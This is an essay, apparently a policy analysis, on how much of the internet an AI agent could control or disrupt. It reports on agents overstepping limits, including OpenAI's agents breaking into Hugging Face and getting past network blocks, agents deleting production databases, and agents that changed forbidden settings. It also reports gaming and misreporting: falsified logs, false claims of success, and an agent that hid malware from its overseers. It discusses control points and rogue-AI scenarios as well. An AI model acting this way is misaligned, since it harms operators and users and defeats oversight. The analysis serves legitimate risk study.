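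The evidence about the agents' attitude to their overseers is more mixed. Their written reasoning often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One agent acknowledged this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which it did. A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences.

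Many agents also gave up their own chance of passing, and some ended their own runs, so that others could learn something. This doesn't fit the common picture of an AI that tries to keep itself running. But it would hardly reassure a network operator if shutting down one agent left hundreds of others working on the same project.

About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done, which is the most worrying finding for anyone who relies on logs. The known cases were small and easy to spot, and the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to fool people. Other tests have produced worse behavior. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented several identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious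 code. When somebody spotted the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

The outside investigation lasted only six days and did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI set its scope and could redact non-public information. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

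### Whether a hacking test is a fair guide

OpenAI's defenders can argue that a test of hacking ability is weak evidence of how an AI system would behave when running a network. The models had reduced safeguards and instructions to exploit software, and OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. When OpenAI later repeated such tests with the instructions and software it uses for its public products, the tendency to break into other systems fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

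The events of May weaken this defence. The agent that tried to get round the internet block on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet and could not open the files it needed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note asking other agents for it. In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, found no button for this, and took full control of the machine to change the time. None of these tasks was about hacking but, as with the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, the agent could not finish them by the permitted route.

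Network operators often face tasks like that. In 2008 YouTube's engineers could not fully restore their service until another company withdrew the false route. An agent told to restore service at once, and able to break into that company's routers, would be in much the same position as the agent with the spreadsheet.

Better instructions and a reviewing model would probably help a great deal, but at scale even a hundredfold improvement may not be enough. If an agent overstepped in 10% of difficult tasks without safeguards, a hundredfold improvement would lower that to 0.1%. An operator that gave its agents 10,000 such tasks a day would still see ten incidents daily. The 10% is hypothetical. No operator has published a real rate, and it could be far lower because most network jobs are much easier than an impossible hacking task.

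The wider record is also inconclusive. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations its models may have affected, and traces similar cases at Google, Meta and Anthropic to badly configured tests. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). These cases arose in research or testing. Companies search their own test records more thoroughly than anyone searches the records of agents working for customers, so the lack of known cases in customer use is only weak reassurance.

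### Narrow permissions

Most of today's operations agents could not do much harm on purpose. AWS's agent waits for approval before each change, and Microsoft's can act only within the permissions a customer has given it. These limits are the best reason to think that a loss of control over infrastructure is not imminent.

OpenAI's agents also had narrow permissions. They could install software packages through an internal service, and they used that access to reach the internet and then another company's servers. A limit on permissions is only as strong as the software that enforces it, and these agents found previously unknown flaws in that software. OpenAI also made this easier by giving many agents the same credentials.

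Even so, the limits were useful. The alerts at OpenAI came when agents scanned the network, overloaded a service or used accounts in unusual ways, all signs of a program going beyond its role. Agents with administrator rights from the start would have had less need to do these things, and OpenAI might have noticed even later. Narrow permissions are therefore a good argument for keeping agents restricted as they are now, but they can't be used to defend single-AI control, which would remove those restrictions.

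### An AI that needs the network

One reply is that an AI system runs on the infrastructure it would control. It can't pursue any goal without power, data centres and connections, so it has a reason to keep that infrastructure running, perhaps a stronger one than a human saboteur has.

An AI system's dependence on the internet is a fair point against stories in which it switches the whole internet off, but the system needs only the parts it runs on. It could keep those working while it cut off a hospital, a rival or the engineers trying to stop it, and it could use the infrastructure in any way a human director could. Keeping the service running well would also give people less reason to turn the system off.

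The reply also depends on the system planning far enough ahead to protect what it needs. OpenAI's agents did not always do so. In early July, they overloaded the internal service they were using to communicate, and it stopped working. According to ITPro, in a January test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target an address that another machine was already using, which made the target unreachable and prevented the model from completing its task. An agent that only has to finish a short job has little reason to protect the network beyond the end of that job.

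### How officials responded in RAND's exercise

The research organisation RAND has studied the people who would have to respond to such an AI system. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published in October, reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. Current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in the last run, and analysts filled the rest.

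In the first half of the RAND exercise, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second half, a week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems worldwide and are taking over factories for unknown reasons. Because RAND's designers scripted the AI's behaviour, the exercise is evidence about what informed people would want and find missing in such a crisis, not that an AI would or could cause one.

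They most wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately. They found some measures that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

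Real events suggest that this worry is justified. OpenAI took days to recognise its own agents' work, even with full access to its records. People can also make the opposite mistake and suspect an AI system of causing ordinary faults. During the US outages of November 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on an unnamed contact's suspicion that superintelligence might be to blame, although Mullin was nearly certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK reports that investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. If one AI system ran the affected networks, investigators would also have to ask whether it had caused the faults deliberately, and they might depend on that system for the logs.

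The participants also wanted to shut down the riskiest systems and leave the rest running. They doubted the government could do this, because it did not know which systems were most vulnerable and would need help from the many companies, some of them abroad, that make and run them. Some suggested physical switches that would work even if an attacker controlled the software. In all four runs, participants discussed ways to attack the AI itself, from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they were unsure what would work. Many thought that by the second half an effective response might be nearly impossible, and they wanted plans and backup systems in place beforehand.

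In one run, participants noticed that everything they proposed required them to talk to companies, allies and the public over telecommunications networks that the rogue AI had probably compromised. An AI system that already operated those networks would not need to compromise them.

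## How much of the internet could one system reach?

In RAND's exercise, a rogue AI had spread through networks worldwide before the participants knew it existed. Sceptics doubt that any one system could get that far, whether by breaking in or at the owners' invitation, because no single account controls the whole internet. According to an automated report sent to RIPE's *routing-wg*, a mailing list for network engineers, the IPv4 routing table contained 79,532 autonomous systems on 17 October 2026. At one a day, an AI system would need almost 218 years to gain control of them all.

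Other counts differ a little. *BGP in 2025* (Huston, 2026) gives 77,900 networks for the start of the year. APNIC (2025), the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, found 83,739 on a day in May 2025, probably because its count included networks that announce only IPv6 addresses. Huston adds that no authoritative copy of the routing table exists for anyone to seize. The number of routes varies by about 50,000 between observation points, because each network receives a different set of routes from its neighbours.

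The top of the naming system is spread out too. The 12 organisations that run the root servers include universities, companies, non-profits and three parts of the US government, and they had 2,003 servers in operation on 11 August 2026, according to Make Tech Easier (2026). When attackers overwhelmed nine of the 13 root identities in October 2002, ordinary browsing was almost unaffected.

### RAND's study of an internet shutdown

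The most careful test of the sceptics' case is a RAND paper about a different problem: whether the US government could shut down the global internet at short notice to stop a rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered routing, DNS and physical disconnection as ways to do this, and found formidable barriers to each.

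The routing plan depends on the Tier 1 providers, the backbone networks that reach the whole internet through free exchange agreements with one another. If they all withdrew their routes at once, nearly the entire internet would probably become unreachable. But someone would have to control all or nearly all of these companies at the same time. Most of them are probably outside the United States, and nobody publishes a definitive list. Monitoring systems would detect withdrawals on that scale and probably trigger automatic rollbacks or filters. A capable AI might also find its own routes through smaller networks.

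Vermeer also looked for a shortcut through BGPsec, an extension of BGP in which each network signs the path a route has taken. The certificates for these signatures trace back to the five regional registries. Someone with the right keys could revoke the Tier 1 providers' certificates, and routers that use BGPsec would then reject those providers' updates. This would affect few networks, because few use BGPsec. In a 2022 survey of operators who had joined a routing security scheme, only 15% had even reviewed or tested it. RPKI's simpler records are much more widely used. About 55% of IPv4 prefixes had a valid one in October 2026, so the registries' power over individual routes, which Cooper and colleagues analysed in 2013, now extends to far more of the internet.

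DNS looked easier to Vermeer. Nine of the 12 root operators have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Shutting down all their servers would not stop name lookups immediately. According to the operators' *FAQ*, fewer than 1% of queries typically require contacting the root, and resolvers can keep its answers for up to two days. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Network administrators can also keep their own copies of the root zone, and a program that already has the numerical addresses it needs does not use DNS.

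The number of root operators matters less if the fault is in the data, because all 12 have committed to serving the same root zone, complete and unmodified. An AI system that could insert a bad entry into that zone would reach all of them, provided the entry passed the cross-checks on zone changes.

Physical disconnection would be the most thorough method and the least practical. There are more than 1,000 internet exchange points, buildings where networks connect to swap traffic, and more than 600 existing or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that thousands of people would have to unplug equipment at hundreds of sites, and that some traffic would still get through on satellites and large companies' private links.

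A handful of exchanges, in cities such as São Paulo, Frankfurt, Amsterdam and London, carry a disproportionate share of international traffic. Vermeer thinks disabling the top 10 to 20 exchanges, together with some important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most internet traffic. An AI system that already operated the switches inside those exchanges could turn off the ports without needing anyone on site to unplug cables.

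A single AI system would also face lower barriers than Vermeer's plan. Vermeer's shutdown had to stop a clever AI from communicating, which is harder than cutting off ordinary users. Losing DNS might barely slow such an AI, but it would stop a nurse from opening a patient-records website. The American government would also have to coerce dozens of reluctant companies within hours, whereas an AI system could acquire its credentials over several years from operators who wanted its help. The paper is therefore strong evidence that nobody could switch off the whole internet, but weaker evidence about how many people one system could cut off.

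### Services are more concentrated than routes

Counting networks makes the internet look more evenly divided than it is. Only 11,176 of the 79,532 autonomous systems carry traffic for others, and 27,939 announce just one prefix. Amazon's main network counts as one autonomous system, the same as a small college's. At the end of 2025, it announced almost 5% of the IPv4 addresses in the routing table, second only to a network of the US Department of Defense. Amazon's share of the cloud business is about five times as large as that address share.

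Measuring dependence on services is harder than counting networks, and the available surveys count different things. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates of cloud revenue. For CDNs, W3Techs' *Usage statistics and market share of Cloudflare* counts websites, while the Web Almanac's *CDN* chapter counts requests made while loading popular pages. *Subresource CDN providers and the Core Web Vitals* covers the images, scripts and fonts that pages load from elsewhere, and W3Techs' *Usage of Cloudflare as DNS server provider* (2026) covers the hosting of DNS records. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) covers the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser.

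| Service | Measured share | What the percentage counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | AWS 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% (third quarter of 2026) | Revenue from cloud infrastructure | TelecomTV |
| CDN, by website | Cloudflare 24.7% (August 2026) | Websites, with large and small ones weighted equally | W3Techs |
| CDN, by page | Cloudflare 58%, Google 21%, Amazon 7% (2025) | Requests for a page's main file on mobile, among the 35% that a CDN answers | Web Almanac |
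| Parts of pages | Cloudflare 44.4%, Amazon 25.3%, Fastly 18.8% | Audited sites that load images, scripts or fonts from the CDN | *Subresource CDN providers* |
| DNS hosting | Cloudflare 15.6% (January 2026) | Websites that use the company's DNS servers | W3Techs |
| Certificates | US authorities 75.9% in the EU, 77.8% in the BRICS countries (2025) | Certificates for those domains, from all US authorities combined | *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* |

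The cloud figures are the easiest to misread because they measure spending. AI now accounts for about a third of that spending, so a company that rents thousands of chips to train a model adds far more to AWS's share than a hospital that stores its records there. The three largest companies together had 61% of the market, down from the 63% that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) reported for a year earlier. They have lost some of their share to newer companies that rent out AI chips.

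W3Techs gives every website equal weight, whether it is an abandoned blog or a bank. The Web Almanac's figures help correct for this by showing that popular sites rely on CDNs more, with 71% of the 1,000 most popular sites using one. Its figures also show that CDNs answer 35% of page requests and Cloudflare answers 58% of those, or about 20% of the total. This is close to the 20.9% of websites that W3Techs (2025) found behind Cloudflare at the end of the same year. However, the Web Almanac can't detect when a site splits its traffic between several CDNs, and it warns against treating its results as true market shares.

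Adding these percentages together would overstate the total, because the same websites appear in several rows. In January 2026, 60% of the sites behind Cloudflare's CDN also used its DNS servers. About 24% of websites therefore depended on the company for at least one of the two services, rather than the 36.5% obtained by adding its CDN share (20.9%) to its DNS share (15.6%).

The last rows need some caution too. A page still works without its font but may not work without its payment script. Several companies issue certificates in the United States, so no one system could control that share unless they all used it. A website's existing certificate also keeps working until it expires or the issuer revokes it. None of these surveys covers sign-in services, which let people use one account for many systems. An outage at a sign-in service can lock staff out of systems that are otherwise running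 normally, as happened to Redshift's customers in October 2025.

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal companies score 1,000. The six largest CDNs in the Web Almanac's data give 58² + 21² + 7² + 5² + 2² + 2² = 3,887, roughly the score of two or three equal companies. The three largest cloud companies contribute 26² + 19² + 16² = 1,293 and the rest add little, so the cloud market scores about the same as seven or eight equal companies. One provider's AI system would have the widest reach in content delivery, where the largest company has a 58% share and the next largest has 21%.

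These findings don't seem to depend much on where researchers measure from. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) compared connections made through different virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another place. The numerical addresses often differed, but the outside services that pages relied on belonged to the same organisations 96% of the time.

### What one provider's own system could affect

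On these figures, an AI system with full control of Cloudflare's network could make about a quarter of the world's websites unreachable. This would probably take only minutes, since changes to the company's settings reach most of its servers in seconds. Some customers could get their sites back online by changing their DNS records to bypass Cloudflare. Those whose DNS records are also at Cloudflare would first have to move them to another company, which takes longer. The other three quarters of websites would stay up, although some would lose images or scripts.

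AWS's share can't be converted into a share of websites in the same way, because its customers range from companies that serve millions of people to companies that serve only their own staff. A system that ran AWS's control planes could reach every customer's account. A system that ran one Tier 1 provider would probably do less lasting damage, because networks with a second provider could send their traffic through that one instead.

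One company also matters far more in some countries than it does on average worldwide. Schneier on Security's *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns* (2025) explains that a government can shut down the internet more easily if the country has a single mobile provider or only two fibre-optic cables to the outside, and that a shutdown would be hard to enforce in the United States. The same applies to an AI system. In the African registry's region, 2,096 networks announce their own prefixes, compared with 29,939 in the region that covers Europe and the Middle East. In July 2025, a fire in one Cairo building, the Ramses Central telecommunications hub, disrupted internet and telephone services across Egypt, and its effects were visible in the worldwide routing table.

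### What a cross-provider agent adds

A vendor's agent that controlled several CDNs would reach few more websites than one that controlled only Cloudflare. At the end of 2025, adding Amazon's CDN, Fastly and Akamai to Cloudflare would have raised the share of all websites reached from 20.9% to at most 24.2%, because nearly three quarters of websites used no CDN that W3Techs monitors. The increase is larger when measured by page requests, from about 20% for Cloudflare alone to about 33% for the six largest CDNs.

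The more serious added risk is that an agent able to change a customer's accounts at two cloud companies could take down a service and its standby copy together. Customers who pay for a second provider also have the most to gain from connecting both providers to one agent.

Agents that work across companies currently use a customer's permissions, so they can't touch the cloud companies' own control planes. Azure SRE Agent, for example, connects to AWS and Google Cloud this way. If the three largest cloud companies all gave one outside agent credentials to their control planes, it would reach systems that account for 61% of cloud revenue. They have little reason to do that, because they compete with one another and sell or build their own agents.

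### Many operators, one model

The percentages above don't apply when many operators run separate copies of one model, but the copies could still fail together. Similarly, in 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crippled 8.5 million computers and led to the cancellation of 2,200 flights in the United States alone, according to Schneier on Security. The computers belonged to many organisations, but managing them separately didn't help because they all ran the same software.

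The comparison with CrowdStrike is limited because the computers in that outage received the same faulty file, while copies of a model at different companies receive different instructions, tools and measurements. The copies would be most likely to fail together if they all encountered the same unusual event, and routing does produce such events. On 1 November 2025 the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 prefixes, and every observation point in Huston's data recorded the drop. The withdrawal was harmless, since the department was only cleaning up its routes, and a day later it announced just 23 prefixes. But if a model tended to mistake mass withdrawals for attacks, copies of it around the world could have made that mistake at the same time.

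Suppose ten operators use agents that each misread such an event once in every 100 times. An average of 0.1 agents will misread each event, whether or not they share a model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least five go wrong together is about one in 40 million. If all ten always make the same mistake, the chance that all ten go wrong is one in 100. Real copies would fall between these extremes, and how often their mistakes coincide matters far more than how many operators use the model. No one has published a measurement of this for agents doing this kind of work.

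An ordinary outage can also make a shared model a single point of failure. Many companies send requests to the model over the internet instead of running it on their own machines. If the developer's service goes down, every agent that depends on it stops. Model developers are already large suppliers of computing services. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic has entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies. That ranking is based on revenue from all kinds of customers, so it doesn't show how many networks depend on Anthropic's models.

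Root server operators deliberately avoid this kind of dependence. The *Root Server System 2026 Technical Diversity Report* (2026) lists three families of operating system, four programs for answering queries and seven routing products that the 12 operators use. A flaw in any one of these is therefore unlikely to stop the whole system. Companies that buy AI agents have no similar arrangement. Each may sensibly choose the best model available, but if they all choose the same one, they will share its weaknesses.

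### Breaking services and running them

An AI system could disrupt far more of the internet than it could fully control. A website needs working routes, DNS, a certificate, a host and often a CDN, and losing any one of them can take it offline. Suppose a system controlled a quarter of the market for each of these five services, and every site chose its suppliers independently. The system could take down 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 76%, of the sites, but it would control all five services for only 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%. In practice many sites buy several services from one company, which makes the first figure smaller and the second larger, but the first would still be much larger than the second.

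Running a service also takes continued cooperation. Pakistan Telecom drew in YouTube's traffic for two hours in 2008, but it couldn't serve the videos. Customers leave a provider that mistreats them, neighbouring networks filter out bad routes, and somebody has to replace broken disks and pay the electricity bill. An AI system could cause an outage without this cooperation, but to keep control it would have to keep the service working well enough for most people to stay.

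A CDN comes closest to combining the two. It usually decrypts a site's traffic, so it can read or alter pages without controlling the site's DNS or servers. Even a CDN that supplies only a script can affect what the page does in a visitor's browser, unless the site has set the browser to reject altered files. The 44.4% of audited sites that load something from Cloudflare are therefore a rough upper limit on the sites whose pages it could tamper with. It could take closer to a quarter of audited sites offline.

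### Who holds write access

All these estimates assume that a provider has given an AI system full control of its network, and outsiders can't check whether any provider has. They can count autonomous systems and CDN customers because routers and browsers need that information to work. But a BGP withdrawal looks the same whether an engineer, a script or a language model issued it. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) had a similar problem studying the servers through which AI agents use outside tools. Servers that required a login were better protected, but the researchers could not examine them as closely.

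Public records of which agents and models can change which infrastructure would settle much of the disagreement. For each agent, an operator would need to state the model and its developer, who hosts it and holds the keys, which control planes it can change, whether a person approves each change, and how much a single command can affect. The root operators' diversity report is a useful precedent that lists the automation tools they use, such as Ansible and Puppet. Records of AI agents would also need to show how many operators use each one. The report omits these counts for its tools, so a reader can't tell whether one product runs on nearly all the servers.

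Operators would object that attackers could use a detailed list to choose which agent to compromise first. A regulator could keep the details confidential and publish totals, such as the share of CDN traffic that agents running on any one model can redirect without human approval. A share of 2% would strongly support the sceptics' case for now, but at 40% the internet's division into 79,532 separate networks would be much less reassuring.

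## Do AI agents make safe changes to live systems?

An AI system that could redirect 40% of CDN traffic would be less worrying if its changes almost never caused harm. Vendors' success figures leave out the changes that failed, so they can't show how often changes cause harm. Researchers have tried to find out by deliberately breaking networks and applications and letting AI models repair them. Journalists have also reported a few cases in which agents damaged real systems.

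### Tests on broken router configurations

The test most relevant to routing is Cornetto, a benchmark from ETH Zurich. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) describes its 231 broken networks, which have 20 to 754 routers each. The layouts come from real networks, but operators keep their configurations secret, so a program writes a plausible working configuration for each network. It then adds one to eight faults from a library of 27, such as giving a router the wrong number for a neighbouring autonomous system or stopping it from announcing a prefix. The configurations average 16,000 lines. The faults change less than half a percent of those lines on average, but in the worst cases they disrupt about half of the network's intended behaviour.

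Cornetto expresses that intended behaviour as a list of rules. One rule might be that traffic from router A can reach a certain prefix, and another that it passes through router B on the way. After a model proposes a repair, software computes how traffic would flow and sorts the affected rules into three groups. F is the number of broken rules that the repair fixed, U is the number it left unfixed, and R is the number of regressions, meaning rules that held before the repair and no longer do. The two main scores are

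fix score = F / (F + U + R)

regression rate = R / (F + U + R)

Suppose faults break ten rules, and a model fixes seven of them but breaks two others. Its fix score is 7/12, or 58%, and its regression rate is 2/12, or 17%. Without the two regressions, its fix score would have been 7/10, or 70%, so a repair that breaks other rules worsens both measures.

Protogeros and colleagues gave nine models a single attempt at each network. GPT-5.2 had the best fix score, 57.8%, with a regression rate of 8.6%. It fully repaired 25.5% of the networks without breaking anything. Claude 4.5 Opus had a lower fix score (44.2%) and a lower regression rate (3.5%), and it fully repaired almost as many networks. All the models did worse on larger networks. When a network had several faults, they often stopped after finding only some of them.

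An agent can normally look things up, try a change and correct it, so a single attempt is a harsh test. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave four models up to 30 steps to work on the same networks. In some runs, the agent could also call a verifier that listed the rules its edits so far would fix or break. The results for GPT-5 mini show the effects of adding the extra steps and the verifier.

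| How GPT-5 mini worked | Fix score | Regression rate |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.9% | 13.3% |
| Up to 30 steps, no verifier | 45.2% | 4.4% |
| Up to 30 steps, with verifier | 40.8% | 1.3% |
| Up to 20 steps, with verifier | 42.7% | 0.9% |
| Up to 30 steps, with verifier and the whole problem supplied at the start | 49.1% | 1.3% |

Verifier feedback cut the regression rate from 4.4% to 1.3%, but the fix score also fell, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checks made the model more conservative. The last row shows that an operator can sometimes gain safety without giving up repairs, since GPT-5 mini did best when it had both the verifier and the full configuration. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, fixed less and broke more when it had both.

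Even a regression rate of 1.3% can do a lot of damage. The faults in Cornetto break about 1,500 rules on average, and at that scale a 1.3% rate means about 20 newly broken rules. The verifier also had an unusual advantage, because it checked the same rules that the benchmark used for scoring. A real operator's list of rules is unlikely to be so complete, and a verifier can't detect violations of a rule that nobody wrote down. The agents also didn't work on a running network, so the results don't cover faults that appear only under live traffic.

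### Newer models on running applications

GPT-5 mini is a small model, and its results are a poor guide to the agents now on sale. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on cloud applications instead of routers. They set up a workplace chat system, an online shop and a business-management program, and introduced faults. An agent then had up to an hour to make the repair while simulated users kept using the application.

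To pass, the agent had to stop the alarm, restore normal service under continuing traffic, and leave protected data and unrelated settings alone. Its repair also had to last when the testers restarted the service or triggered the fault again. The best model configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Averaged over low and high reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%.

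Most failed repairs are not harmful in themselves, and in 325 of the 3,000 trials the agent ran out of time or steps. More worryingly, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit in 448 trials, about 15%. More than half of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault. Some may have been harmless, and because the agents could not see the checks, they may not always have known which settings were off limits. An agent with broad permissions on a real network would often lack the same information.

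The agents usually found the right repair quickly, making their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. Their main weakness was judging when they had finished. In 672 trials, an agent made every change in the reference solution and still failed. In about half of these, it declared success while the service was still unhealthy. In nearly all the others, it failed a safety check, often because it kept changing settings it had already fixed. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased pass rates only from 39% to 44%.

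Fu and colleagues used only 20 tasks, so small differences between models mean little, and they did not give the same tasks to engineers. They cite a separate benchmark, DBA-Bench, in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. However, DBA-Bench covers one kind of database and doesn't show how today's best models would do on routers.

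A fix can also work and still be a bad idea. In one *DiagDBench* (2026) example, GPT-6 Astra tried to speed up a film database that a long-running transaction was blocking. Over ten rounds, it ended users' sessions and refreshed the database's statistics, with modest gains. A human administrator objected that ending active sessions could interrupt other people's work and that the agent should have coordinated with them. The agent also repeatedly removed connections that a background job kept recreating, without tracing the job. This is a single case, but a test that measured only the database's speed would have missed most of the administrator's objections.

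Unclear instructions increase the risk. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Fu et al., 2026) tested agents on requests that left the action, target or scope vague, as engineers' requests often do. The agents overstepped the intended limits in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. An operator could reduce this by writing clearer requests or by having the agent ask before it acts, but asking gives up some of the speed that makes agents attractive.

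### The Kiro outage

In December 2025 a fault interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, for 13 hours in one of AWS's regions in China. Two months later the Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. According to The Standard, the newspaper reported that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that Amazon's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator and that no second person had to review their changes. One engineer called the outage "entirely foreseeable", according to LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026).

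Amazon blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions the engineer was working under) and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. It says the event was brief and that no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that this engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool, but Amazon calls that claim "entirely false". PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* gives the location as China, which Amazon's own statement does not mention.

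The two accounts conflict less than the argument between the companies suggests. In its statement, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment, and the Financial Times did mention the permissions. Kiro could not have caused the outage without those permissions, but having them did not require it to delete the environment. It is unclear whether anyone approved the deletion.

Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake, but safety depends on how often engineers would make it. Amazon said that its AI tools were no more prone to mistakes than people, but gave no figures. It responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems. This is sensible whether the cause was a bad decision or an excessive permission, since a reviewer can catch either.

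### PocketOS loses its database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides reservation and payment software to car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, and should have had no reason to touch the live data. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that the deletion took about nine seconds and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

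An AI coding agent deleted a company's production database. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent used an access token with broad permissions. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* stresses the role of the cloud provider, Railway, because a single command to its system erased the backups along with the database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane, the company's founder, criticises the agent, Railway, and an industry that he thinks markets AI safety faster than it delivers it.

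Railway largely accepted that its safeguards needed work. Abdelwahab, writing for the company, says it had designed most of its protections for people using its website. A customer who deletes a project there must confirm the deletion and then has 48 hours to reverse it. Agents tend instead to send commands directly to Railway's programming interface, as Cursor did. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its delay on deletions.

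Kiro and Cursor used access they had been given, unlike OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, which broke in. Both are coding tools, so these cases may not be typical of agents built for operations, and the damage was small by the standards of internet infrastructure. The speed is still a warning, because nobody could have stepped in during a nine-second deletion, whereas an engineer had time to stop Cloudflare's faulty clean-up task partway through.

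### Agents as first responders

Some engineers still want to give agents more responsibility for live systems. Boris Tane, who is building a company on the idea, wants agents to replace people as the first responders to failures. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that companies organise this work around a shortage of human attention. They set alarms only for serious problems because each alarm might wake an engineer. An agent can look at every small anomaly, dismiss the false alarms and investigate the rest, so it may catch a fault while it is still minor. It would call an engineer only for a problem it could not solve, and hand over the evidence it had collected.

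Tane also wants agents to examine each software change before it goes live, which could prevent some incidents. For repairs, the agent would usually write a proposed change and explain why it was safe, then act only if an engineer approved it, although Tane also leaves room for automatic fixes. As a very cautious first step, Tane recommends giving an agent read access, letting it investigate one noisy alarm for two weeks, and counting how often an engineer finds something it missed.

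Anthropic already uses Claude in a similar way to investigate failures in the systems that build and test its code. *Claude on call* describes an engineer who heard at 10pm that about 44 tests were not running. Claude found that they had stopped when somebody switched on a software feature that morning. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and a mistake in a testing system mostly delays the company's own engineers. But it is a good example of the tedious work that Tane wants to spare people.

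Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects agents to handle many incidents well, because a control system must be complex to cope with a wide range of faults, and AI agents are complex enough. That complexity also makes their behaviour hard for people to predict, and he thinks better models may be even harder to predict. One example is OpenAI's agents, which broke through security controls to finish a task, something that would seem unreasonable if a colleague did it.

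Hochstein worries most about an incident that the agents can't solve, where their first few attempted repairs each make it worse. Engineers who then step in have to understand the original fault, everything the agents have changed, and what the agents might do next. The agents may also keep making changes that interfere with the engineers' efforts to restore the service.

Tane and Hochstein agree that agents could do most of the routine work, but Hochstein is more doubtful that an agent will recognise a problem it can't solve and call for help. The evidence from Incident-Arena supports this doubt. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 trials. They declared the work complete in 549 of those, and an agent that believes it has finished has no reason to call for help.

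There is also some evidence that agents can leave a service worse off than if they had done nothing. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) put agents in charge of online applications for 90 minutes while about 60 faults arrived, with around six active at a time, and compared each run with one in which nobody intervened. With the model Kimi K2.5, five of nine agent systems left users worse off than doing nothing, and the worst increased the disruption by half. With GPT-5.6 Luna, eight of the nine reduced it. A simple program that followed fixed rules also made things worse, so this danger is not unique to AI.

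None of the systems Tian and colleagues tested repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. They deliberately used far more faults than an ordinary hour would bring and kept costs low, so the results may understate what the best models can do. On a different benchmark that presents one fault at a time, leading agents fix up to 78.5% of faults. The two tests used different models and applications, but the results fit Hochstein's expectation that agents will do well on ordinary faults and badly when several overlap.

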